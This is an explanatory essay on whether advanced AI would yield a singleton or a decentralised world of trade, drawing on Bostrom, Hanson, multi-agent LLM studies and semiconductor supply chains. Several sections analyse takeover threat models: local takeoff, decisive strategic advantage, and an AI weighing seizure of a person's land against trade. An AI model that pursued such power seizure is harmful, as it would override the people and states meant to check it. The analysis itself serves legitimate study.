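# Will advanced AI produce a singleton or preserve a decentralised world of markets and trade?

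## What is a singleton, and what is the alternative?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, which is now common in debates about how artificial intelligence (AI) might change the distribution of power. Some writers think that a sufficiently capable AI system, or the company or state that controls one, could gain such a large lead that everyone else would have to accept its rule. Others expect AI to spread through the world economy as earlier technologies did, leaving many independent powers that specialise, trade and keep one another in check. Arguments on both sides involve the economics of specialisation, the mathematics of growth, the costs of running large organisations and the use of military force.

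### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (1998) used the word "singleton" on a mailing list while admitting that he still lacked a good definition of it. He was sure, however, that the concept did not imply "a unity of mind", since a singleton could contain one mind or many. The definition that later writers use comes from Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006. Under this definition, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, but several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

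Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Two of his other examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as a single agency. He says the same of a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can check on one another easily enough, an outsider does better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone has adopted it. If it also prescribes enough for the whole world to act in concert, the result is a singleton.

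According to Bostrom, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, where everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. An arms race is the standard example.

Under Bostrom's definition, a shared moral code counts as a singleton only if it produces effectively coordinated behaviour at the level of world society. Today's norms fail that condition, since states that profess a norm against aggression still arm against each other and go to war. This answers a reader who objected, in the comments under *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if a shared moral code can qualify, "then we are already in a singleton". The definition leaves open how much coordination is enough, so the boundary is vague for singletons without a ruler. It is much sharper for a government or a machine, where one can ask whether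 anybody is able to defy it.

A singleton need not run daily life, so it could coexist with markets. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, which contains an enormous variety of people and organisations pursuing their own ends. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. The *Singleton* encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, also allows for diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. Under such an order, firms could compete, prices could move and people could grow rich or go bankrupt, but they could not overturn the agency at the top.

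The alternative is a decentralised, or multipolar, order, in which several independent powers at the top level deal with one another by trade, treaty and deterrence, and none can overrule the rest. The present world is an example. Its states differ hugely in strength, and the United Nations cannot compel the strongest of them. Large companies or AI systems could also be such powers if nobody stood above them. Inequality alone does not make a singleton. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, distinguishes being "more powerful than anybody" from being "more powerful than everybody". A state that could defeat any single rival, but would lose to a coalition of them, is still one power among several.

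### Authority, ownership and allocation

Much of the argument about AI and centralisation conflates three questions that can have different answers in the same world. The first is who has final authority, meaning who can overrule whom. The second is how concentrated ownership is, meaning how many owners hold the land, factories, data centres and shares. The third is how goods and work are allocated. This can happen by price, where a buyer who values something more outbids one who values it less, or by command, where a manager or official assigns it. In slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) treat both organisations and markets as information processors, which take in knowledge and produce decisions about who gets what.

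A few cases show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Final authority in the world | Ownership | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal world republic with free markets | One agency | Dispersed | Mostly by price |
| World dictatorship with a planned economy | One agency | Concentrated in the state | By command |
| Planned retail chain in a competitive economy | Several states | One firm among many | Command inside the firm, price outside it |
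| The Soviet Union in the Cold War | Rival powers | Concentrated in each planned state | Mostly by command within it |

The retail chain is the most familiar of these. Its head office decides how many crates go to each warehouse, and the warehouses don't bid against each other. But the chain buys from suppliers and sells to customers at a price, and can lose both to a competitor. Even successful planning on that scale has no direct bearing on whether the world has one ruler. Nor does the presence of markets settle the question, because a single owner can use something like a market internally. *Why Coase needs Hayek*, an online essay, gives a small example with AI models. In its experiment, having one advanced model assign questions to other models cost four times as much as letting the models compete for them, and produced worse results.

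Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in the chapter *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. But their formal model is narrower. In his comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb describes it as a model of decision rights in an organisation with a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". If AI shifts decisions towards headquarters, the immediate result is more command inside firms, perhaps in larger firms. It would take a further argument to show that this leads to one final authority over the world.

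In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines AI systems striking millions of small bargains for their owners, while a state acts as "framework guarantor", enforcing contracts and keeping the peace. His scheme would greatly extend the use of prices to allocate resources. But it could operate under one world government as well as under two hundred national ones, so its success would not by itself keep the world decentralised.

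### Terms used in the debate

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else if it chose to. A state would have one if it had a weapon that could disarm all its rivals before any of them struck back. The holder might never use its advantage. In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, the economist Robin Hanson spoke of an entity that ends up with "the option of becoming one kind of Bostromian singleton".

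One route to such a lead is a *local takeoff*, a rapid rise in AI capability confined to one project or country. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson describes this as a "local singularity", in which a small country or large corporation makes an advance that helps it make the next one, and repeats this until it can take over before anyone stops it. If firms across the world made the same gains at about the same time, the takeoff would not be local, however fast it was.

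*Lock-in* means that a state of affairs has become very hard to reverse and will stay that way for a very long time. A dictatorship would be locked in if its surveillance uncovered every plot within a week of the plot's start. A singleton is not necessarily locked in, since a world republic could vote to dissolve itself.

*Autarky* means self-sufficiency, producing what one needs without trading. Hanson says the small tribes in which most humans lived until a few centuries ago came close to it. *Closure* measures self-sufficiency as the share of its inputs that a productive system can make for itself. If each part counts equally, a factory that makes 95 of the 100 parts it uses has a closure of 95%, but it still stops if the other five do not arrive. Hanson also discusses an imagined machine with closure near 100%, a refrigerator-sized factory that turns a few standard chemicals into any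 consumer product and into copies of itself.

*Comparative advantage* is the ability to make a good while giving up less of other goods than another producer would. A producer can have it even if they are worse at making everything. Suppose an automated firm can produce 10 machines or 20 tonnes of grain in a day, and a farmer can produce 1 machine or 10 tonnes. The firm is better at both, but it gives up half a machine for each tonne of grain, while the farmer gives up only a tenth of one. The farmer therefore has the comparative advantage in grain. If they can trade cheaply and safely, both gain when the firm buys grain from the farmer at any price between a tenth of a machine and half a machine per tonne.

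That last condition concerns the costs of dealing with other people. A *transaction cost* is the cost for separate parties to find each other, agree terms and enforce them. You might want to pay a neighbour not to use a leaf blower on Sundays, but settling the price and policing the deal would take more trouble than the quiet is worth. An *internal coordination cost* is the cost of directing and monitoring work inside one organisation, such as the salary of a regional manager who checks on branch managers. The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the two. As the online essay *Cores and Seams* retells his account, firms exist because hiring people and directing them is often cheaper than negotiating a new deal for each task. A firm stops growing when running the hierarchy costs as much as using the market.

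*Local knowledge* is what people on the spot know about their particular circumstances, and it is often hard to write down. For example, a shopkeeper may be able to tell from the weather which customers will come in, while the head office cannot. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act, negotiate or buy on someone's behalf. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent compares the fee that residents charge for diesel fumes on their street with the cost of a detour, then either pays the fee or reroutes the truck.

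### Who expects what

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Yudkowsky expects large jumps in capability in one place, which could let a single project form one. He argued in 2008 that a well-designed singleton might be better than many agents forever arming against each other. Hanson holds that the worldwide division of labour is too valuable to give up, so the parts of the future economy will keep depending on one another. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to make bargaining easy enough for markets to settle disputes that now go to regulators. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make centralised control more feasible and more efficient, by capturing local knowledge and processing more information than any headquarters can today. Millidge, an AI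 researcher, suspects that the two outcomes may not stay distinct, because AI systems that cooperate closely enough could merge into something like a singleton.

Emerj, a firm that studies the business uses of AI, interviewed 32 researchers with doctorates about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. According to Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, about 58% expected AI to remain fragmented, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% answered neither or both. The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was that competition between firms and between states would keep their AI systems separate.

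The survey is very weak evidence. Emerj's articles are undated, but they treat the rollout of 5G phone networks as current news and group forecasts into periods starting in 2021, which suggests that the survey dates from 2019 or 2020, before today's AI agents. Calling the respondents "AI researchers" is also slightly inaccurate, since Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* says that "almost all" of the 32 worked in the field. The percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 32 but do fit 14, 5 and 5 out of 24, so perhaps a quarter of the sample gave no usable answer to this question. Even if those 24 had been a random sample, the true share expecting fragmentation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. They were probably not random, and Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* says that people who take the singularity seriously may have been more likely to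 respond.

The wording of Emerj's survey is a bigger problem than its numbers. Emerj asked whether future AI would "have a tendency to fragment, or to cluster into a singular intelligence", and treated the clustered outcome as roughly Bostrom's singleton. James Hughes answered in terms of power, replying that a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google or Russia. Roger Schank answered in terms of software design, replying that a program built to handicap horse races contains little that is useful for running a business. Emerj counted both as votes for fragmentation, but thousands of specialised AI systems under a single world government would be fragmented in Schank's sense and a singleton in Bostrom's.

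## Why do people and firms specialise and trade, and would AI systems?

The economic case for expecting a decentralised world rests largely on specialisation. People and firms that make a few things well and buy the rest depend on one another, so a group that wants to rule everyone else risks having its suppliers refuse to serve it. Specialisation and markets could both exist under a singleton, but specialisation makes it harder for one group to break away from the rest of the world and overpower it.

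### Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky"

Hanson wrote *Dreams of Autarky* for readers who, like him, expected enormous technological change. He thought they shared a bias towards imagining machines and communities that need very little from outside. Besides the local takeoff and the refrigerator-sized factory, his examples include space colonies, AI with the full breadth of a human mind, and private legal systems. He argues that people still picture the future as a collection of small, nearly self-sufficient tribes because human minds evolved in such tribes and the worldwide division of labour is very recent.

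His figures for manufacturing show that a better technology can still be far from self-sufficient. He put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and its physical equipment at about 5%. Machines that build things atom by atom would at most make that equipment cheap. To save most of the rest, a factory would also have to automate quality control, waste management and recovery from errors inside a single device.

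The appeal to evolution is the weaker part of the argument, because people can hold a true belief for a bad reason. The bias also has a simpler explanation, which Blenkinsop (1999) gave in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a mailing-list reply to an early version of the essay: it is easier to think about a complicated world if you ignore most of the connections in it. Hanson's better argument is that new technology helps connected groups too. A small isolated group may become more capable, but a small group that trades with everyone else will still be far ahead of it.

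Hanson's argument is about what people will choose. He accepts that a high degree of autarky is physically possible, and says the question is whether people will think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Most people who want to be rich will probably think they don't. But a group that wants power or security might accept being poorer, and a takeover needs only one such group with the means. Hanson remarks that people are surprisingly willing to restrict trade between nations. He thinks they fail to realise how much they gain from it, but whatever their reasons, they sometimes choose self-sufficiency even though it makes them poorer. His argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about most of the economy than as a reason to rule out an exception.

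### Why specialisation pays

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* with the division of labour, which he thought had done more than anything else to make work productive. Becker and Murphy (1994) turned this idea into a model in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992. In their model, all workers start with the same abilities, and making the economy's one good requires many tasks. A worker who does only a tenth of the tasks has ten times as long for each as a worker who does them all, and can spend part of that time learning to do it well. For example, surgeons who operate every day are better at it than doctors who operate occasionally, even if they were equally gifted as students.

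If *n* people share the tasks equally, output per person before coordination costs is

B(n) = A × n^θ

where *A* depends on general knowledge and θ measures how much time spent learning a task raises productivity at it. Against this stands C(n), the cost per person of coordinating the specialists, which includes shirking, misunderstandings and haggling over shares. The best team size is the one at which an extra member would add exactly as much to C as to B.

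Suppose B is 10 times the square root of *n* and C equals *n*. Someone working alone gets 9 units. The best team has 25 people, who each get 50 minus 25, or 25 units. If C halves for every team size, the best team grows to 100 people and each gets 50 units, so easier coordination makes people richer and also more dependent on others.

A "team" in this model can include workers from many firms. A company that supplies car doors to General Motors belongs to the team that makes the car. The model therefore explains how finely people divide work, but not whether they do it through a market or under a boss.

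Smith thought the size of the market limited specialisation. Becker and Murphy think coordination costs usually limit it before market size does. A large city has enough sick children for every paediatrician to concentrate on one disease, but parents often don't know which disease their child has and would have to visit several doctors to find out. But growing knowledge encourages specialisation. By Becker and Murphy's figures, probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by about 1990.

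Other causes of specialisation don't involve learning. A chip factory is very expensive to build, so a few large ones can make chips more cheaply than a small one in every town. Geography also matters, because copper can only be mined where there are deposits.

### What changes when minds can be copied

Every human surgeon takes years to train. An AI model also takes a great deal of training, but copying it costs very little, so a thousand copies could each be skilled in surgery, tax law and bridge design without having to choose between them. In Becker and Murphy's equation, this takes θ to zero, because an AI gains nothing from having longer to learn each task if it already has the skill. B then no longer depends on *n*, and Becker and Murphy note that in that case "teams" of one are efficient as long as coordination costs rise with team size. Under this model, perfectly copyable AIs would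 therefore lack the reason to specialise that doctors have.

Learning by doing is a weaker cause of specialisation among AI systems than among people, but it remains one. When one copy of a model learns something on the job, its developer can train the lesson into every other copy, but only if the developer can see the records of that work. A hospital or a weapons laboratory may refuse to share them. Copying also requires the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so two rival companies that keep their weights secret can still have different skills and reason to trade.

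Fixed costs remain, and they may matter more than before. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $1 an hour. Ten countries that each trained their own would spend $10 billion before getting any work done, while sharing one would cost them $1 billion in total. Most would prefer to buy from whoever has already trained one. They would still be trading, but nine buyers would depend on one seller. So although copyable skills remove one reason for having many different kinds of mind, they also give many customers a reason to rely on a few suppliers.

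Copying an AI system also doesn't create more mines, ports or power stations, so a group with unlimited expertise would still need a source of chips and materials.

### A trade between a person and an AI

A person can gain by trading with an AI that is better at everything, just as the farmer gains by selling grain to an automated firm. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or, with a robotic kitchen, 100 meals. In the same time, a person can make 1 design or 5 meals. The AI is 100 times as fast at designs and 20 times as fast at meals.

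Let *p* be the price of a meal, counted in designs. A person who wants designs can spend an hour making 1 design, or spend it cooking 5 meals and sell them for 5*p* designs. Cooking is better if 5*p* is greater than 1, so the person will sell at any price above 0.2. The AI gives up 1 design for every meal it makes, so it does better to buy meals at any price below 1. Both sides gain at any price between 0.2 and 1 design per meal.

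At a price of 0.5 designs per meal, the person gets 2.5 designs for an hour of cooking, instead of the 1 they could have made in that time. The AI gets 5 meals for 2.5 designs, when cooking them itself would have meant making 5 fewer designs. Together they gain 4 designs for each hour the person cooks, and the price affects only how they divide that gain.

This holds whether or not the AI is kind, as long as its time is scarce, so that an hour spent cooking is an hour not spent designing. It would still hold with more AIs if running each one costs something, but more AIs would change the price of an AI's time, and with it the wage.

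### What the example leaves out

The person's hour of cooking saves the AI three minutes. No buyer will pay more for that hour than the price of three minutes of AI time. If AIs rent for $2 an hour, the most the person can earn is 10 cents an hour. If a shortage of chips pushes the rent up to $400, the limit rises to $20. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage exists at which both sides would rather trade than not, but that wage may be too low to live on.

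In the example, the person can always eat the 5 meals, because cooking takes only time. Real meals also need land and energy, which the owners of AIs want too. Suppose that the land and energy needed to sustain a person for each working hour could instead run an AI for six minutes, long enough for it to make 10 meals, twice as many as the person makes in the hour. A landowner with access to enough chips would then do better by renting to a data centre than to a farm that feeds cooks. People who own land or shares could live on the income, but people who have only their labour to sell could not. The textbook theorem takes the number of people as given, so it does not show whether employing a person is a good use of the land and energy that keep that person alive.

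The theorem also assumes that both sides keep what they own. In the example, the AI can gain at most 32 designs from trade in an eight-hour day. If the person's land could run another AI for just one hour a day, taking the land would gain it 100. The AI would then do better to trade only if seizing the land lost it more than 68 designs a day through fighting, punishment and lost cooperation from others. Leasing the land would narrow the gap, but the AI would have to pay rent for land it could take.

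In 1999, Blenkinsop raised a similar problem with Hanson's essay. A general who stages a coup takes over a country whose people already depend on one another, and then wrecks its economy or tries to control more of it. Their interdependence does not stop him, and it makes the country worth taking. Gains from trade give a stronger party a reason to keep a weaker one in business, but those gains may be small compared with the value of what the weaker one owns. The weaker party's protection has to come from law, deterrence or the difficulty of seizing its property.

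### The case for specialised AI systems

Hanson expected AI systems to depend on one another, which is a separate question from whether they would depend on people. He observed that small pieces of software were cheap to run and copy but expensive to adapt when circumstances changed, while people were expensive but adaptable. He suspected that software would collectively be much smarter than people long before any single program could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, have made this look wrong. A single model can now converse, write software and solve problems at the level of a doctoral student, though it sometimes makes silly mistakes.

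The engineer Eric Drexler made a related forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues summarise it in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services with limited tasks than from a single agent. They revive the idea under the name "patchwork AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, no agent can produce a financial report alone, so one gathers market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinating agent writes the report.

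Their economic argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often settle for a cheaper one that is good enough. Krier, a co-author of the paper, made the same point in a post that the online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* quotes and disputes. He wrote that people who expect one model to do everything forget that "inference costs and context windows are finite". Inference means running a trained model, and a context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

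Whether the cost argument favours specialised models depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per task and gets 1% wrong, while a small specialised model costs 1 cent and gets 3% wrong. If each mistake costs $1, the average total cost per task, including mistakes, is 11 cents for the general model and 4 cents for the specialised one. If each mistake costs $10, the totals are 20 cents and 31 cents. The specialised model is cheaper overall when a mistake costs less than $4.50. On these numbers, small models would do most routine work and general models would do the work where errors are expensive, which probably includes most of what matters for gaining or resisting power.

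*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) also argues that the usual objections to specialising people become arguments for specialising machines. A person who tightens the same bolt for thirty years loses something that a robot doesn't. But this shows only that specialisation doesn't harm the machines, and their owners will still compare narrow machines with general ones on price.

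Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as specialised. Specialisation creates lasting dependence only when it is slow or expensive to undo. Human accountants need chemists because they can't quickly become chemists themselves. A reader replying to *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argued that even a very powerful general model needs the context of a particular job, and that supplying this context specialises the model. That is true in a sense, but a model specialised by its instructions can switch from accounting to chemistry as soon as someone gives it new ones, so this kind of specialisation doesn't create lasting dependence.

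Specialised AI systems also need not have separate owners. *The gathering swarm*, a post by Gharbawi on a blog for Bank of England staff, compares distributed AI with ant colonies and the neurons of a brain. A million narrow agents could all belong to one company, just as a brain's specialised neurons all belong to one person.

### Does a team of agents beat a single one?

If dividing work among AI agents made them much more capable, a lone general model would be at a disadvantage. Developers have tested this by building teams of language-model agents that plan, check or debate one another's work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records from seven popular multi-agent systems and noted that the systems' gains on standard tests were often minimal. Some agents withheld information that others needed, or ignored what another agent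 had told them.

Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure while holding tools, instructions and computing budgets constant. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, the best team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, the worst team scored 70% lower. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, so the benefit of teams may shrink as models improve.

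The team with the 80.8% gain had a central coordinator. In the same experiments, agents multiplied errors about 17-fold when they worked independently, but about 4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. So even where dividing the work helped most, the successful arrangement looked more like a firm with a manager than like a market.

Many apparent gains also come from extra computing. A debate among five agents uses far more of it than a quick answer from one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single quick answer and a fairer test was also available. The team tied or lost in 53 of them when the single model could make several attempts and combine them. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models given repeated attempts or a matched budget.

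Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single agents and teams on questions that required chaining several facts together. Both had the same allowance of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither arrangement could do any useful reasoning with so few.

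They explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything the single agent can see, and let M be a message that one agent writes to another based on C. M cannot contain more information about the right answer than C does, just as a summary of a report cannot contain more facts than the report. The theorem implies an advantage for the single agent only if that agent makes full use of C. Models often overlook material in long documents, so a team that sorts through the material first may do better.

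Other results from 2026 are mixed. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team only tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times the computing power. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reported that two kinds of team gained 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points at comparable cost on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the same test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debating agents scored 1.5 points lower than a single agent. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that pairing a planner with an executor was slightly more successful on office tasks, especially hard ones, but cost more. Except on tasks that split cleanly, these differences are too small to make specialised teams much more powerful than a good general model.

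These tests leave out the situation in which human trade is most useful. In nearly all of them, one experimenter controls every agent and could give all the evidence to a single one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication can add information only if the agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. They need all three results to do better than guessing. Even when agents hold different evidence, they may fail to pool it. In an experiment that split the evidence among debating agents, they did worse than random guessing among four options. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs and found that many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers.

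In a real economy, the evidence starts out divided among hospitals, firms and governments that do not want to share it. The experiments therefore suggest that an owner with a strong general model has little need for other AI systems to do its thinking, but they provide little evidence about whether the owner needs other people's data, factories or land. They count against Drexler's forecast more than against Hanson's broader claim about the world economy.

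### Millidge on minds that give up self-sufficiency

Millidge argued in July 2026 that better communication will make individual minds less self-sufficient. A mind can solve a problem from scratch or reuse somebody else's solution, as people do when they watch a repair video. He pictures a civilisation's knowledge as a sphere, where problems inside already have answers and only those at the surface need original thought. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3 divided by its radius, so doubling the radius halves the share of problems that need original thought. Most minds would then need to be good at finding and adapting answers, and only specialists would look for new ones.

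Humans can plan, learn, explore and look after themselves because their ancestors had to survive with little outside help. Millidge thinks that once minds can exchange skills quickly, a single mind will no longer combine all these abilities. Humans exchange skills through language, which is slow, and he expects AI systems to have the equivalent of thousands of such channels. They could then rely on others for most abilities, as a liver cell relies on the rest of the body. Probes sent to distant stars would be an exception, since they could not wait years for an answer.

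Easy communication could also have the opposite effect. If an AI can download a skill in a second, it can also keep the skill, and will not need the supplier next time. People have to keep going back to their dentist because they cannot copy what the dentist knows. Millidge recognises that storing and searching many skills takes resources, and that old skills may need converting before a newer mind can use them. His forecast depends on these burdens being heavy enough that minds borrow skills instead of storing them, but light enough that borrowing is easy.

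Even if Millidge is right about individual minds, a body made of dependent cells can be largely self-sufficient, and he expects that minds may form a larger self-sufficient whole in the same way. His argument also isn't evidence against a singleton, because he assumes from the start that none exists.

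## How far could a group with advanced AI do without the world's supply chains?

A group with a strong general AI model may need few outside experts, but it still needs chips, machinery, metals and electricity. If it buys them from people it hopes to rule, those people can stop selling. AI chips are a good place to start, because AI cannot run without them and many countries help to make each one.

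### From sand to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the leading AI chips, designs them with specialised software and pays other firms to make them. Three firms based in the United States supplied 85% of such software, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association.

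In one typical route, American mines supply the raw material for silicon, a Japanese firm grows the silicon into a single large crystal, and a South Korean firm slices the crystal into thin wafers. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints circuits on the wafers, using as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment.

The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. Each contains about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. Trumpf, a German firm, makes the laser that vaporises droplets of molten tin to produce the light, and Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors that direct it. American and Japanese researchers began the underlying work in the 1980s, but chipmakers did not start using the machines in production until 2018.

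The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the processors for Nvidia's best chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the stacks of very fast memory that the processors need. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory, and the finished chips go into servers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online analysis revised in May 2026, estimates that the hardware of a server with eight such chips costs about $275,000. The building, cooling, networking and power equipment bring the total to about $425,000, so more than a third of the total goes to other industries, such as the makers of electrical transformers.

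The shares below are Varas and colleagues' figures for 2019.

| Stage | Who led it in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Design software and reusable circuit designs | United States, 74% |
| Design of logic chips, which do the calculating | United States, 67% |
| Manufacturing equipment of all kinds | United States, 41%; Japan, 32% |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands, practically 100% |
| Photoresist | Japan, 90% |
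| Fabrication of logic chips below 10 nanometres | Taiwan, 92%; South Korea, 8% |
| Fabrication of memory chips | South Korea, 44% |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | China and Taiwan, over 60% together |

Some of these shares have since changed. TSMC, for example, now makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan, but a new fab in Arizona still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

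A cheap input can be as hard to do without as an expensive one. Chipmakers use a gas called C4F6 to etch memory chips, and once they have calibrated a plant for it, they cannot switch to another gas. Sales of C4F6 in 2019 were about $250 million, or 0.06% of the value of all chips sold. Varas and colleagues estimated that losing any one of the three largest suppliers, which were in Japan, Russia and South Korea, could cost memory makers $10 billion to $18 billion in sales. If the loss were permanent, new suppliers would take two to three years to fill the gap. Even a one-hour power cut at a single Taiwanese plant in December 2020 affected 10% of the world's supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Memory chips and electricity were scarce in 2026, and a company that is short of either gains little from buying more processors.

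### What self-sufficiency would cost

Varas and colleagues also estimated what it would have cost for every major region to make all the chips it used in 2019. The regions would have had to invest an extra $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion upfront, then spend an extra $45 billion to $125 billion a year. Chip prices would have risen by 35% to 65%. Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem* quotes their remark that the annual cost would nearly wipe out the industry's profits, which were $126 billion in 2019. That is true only at the top of their range, since $45 billion would be a little over a third of those profits.

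The study's sponsors had an interest in its conclusions, since it recommended open trade and subsidies, and American chip companies gain from both. Even if its figures are right, they are too small to stop a determined great power. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a follow-up by the same two organisations, projected about $2.3 trillion of private investment in the industry anyway, and a government that thought AI could make it supreme would be unlikely to give up because its chips cost 65% more.

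Time is a more serious obstacle than money. Varas and colleagues estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. They assumed that the rest of the world would do the work together, and that ASML and the Japanese chemical companies would still sell to the builders. A group that had also lost those suppliers would first have to learn to make their products.

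National chip programmes have mostly aimed to add plants at home rather than to make a country self-sufficient. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in grants and a 25% tax credit for building plants, and the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India have started or enlarged their own programmes. The plants still rely on imported equipment and materials.

China has come closest to seeking independence across the whole supply chain. When BCG studied its "Made in China 2025" plan, Chinese-owned chip plants met 14% of the country's demand, and BCG expected the plan to raise this to between 25% and 40% by 2025. Even at 40%, China would still import most of its chips or buy them from foreign-owned plants after ten years of effort. It still depends heavily on foreign supply for AI chips, as the American export controls have shown.

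### When a supplier becomes a weapon

Economists often describe mutual dependence as a reason for restraint, since a country that attacks its supplier also hurts itself. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that it can also be a source of power. Many international networks grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer does best by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, for instance, and a rival service would be of little use to a bank until other banks joined. A government with legal authority over such a hub can use it as an instrument of state power, even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

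Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use its control of a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either also requires suitable laws and institutions at home. In their case studies, the United States and its allies could do both with financial messages. The United States could watch internet traffic by itself, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut off.

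The older view, which Farrell and Newman attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, was that networks would have several hubs and that lopsided dependence would fade. The chip industry gives some support to both views. Varas and colleagues counted more than 50 chokepoints, places in the supply chain where one region had at least 65% of the market. But those chokepoints are in different countries, so whoever holds one usually needs the others.

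The same trade can therefore give a would-be ruler power over its rivals and make it dependent on them. A government that controls the best chips can deprive its rivals of computing power, but a rival that refines the metals in that government's motors and missiles can retaliate by withholding them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this use of trade as exploiting a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage", which is much less than supremacy. To gain supremacy, a group would have to keep control of supplies that others need while no longer depending on supplies that others control.

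### American chips and Chinese rare earths

The United States and China have been testing how well each can do without the other's supplies. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2024, after a further round of American restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China imposed controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors, and it widened the controls in October. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

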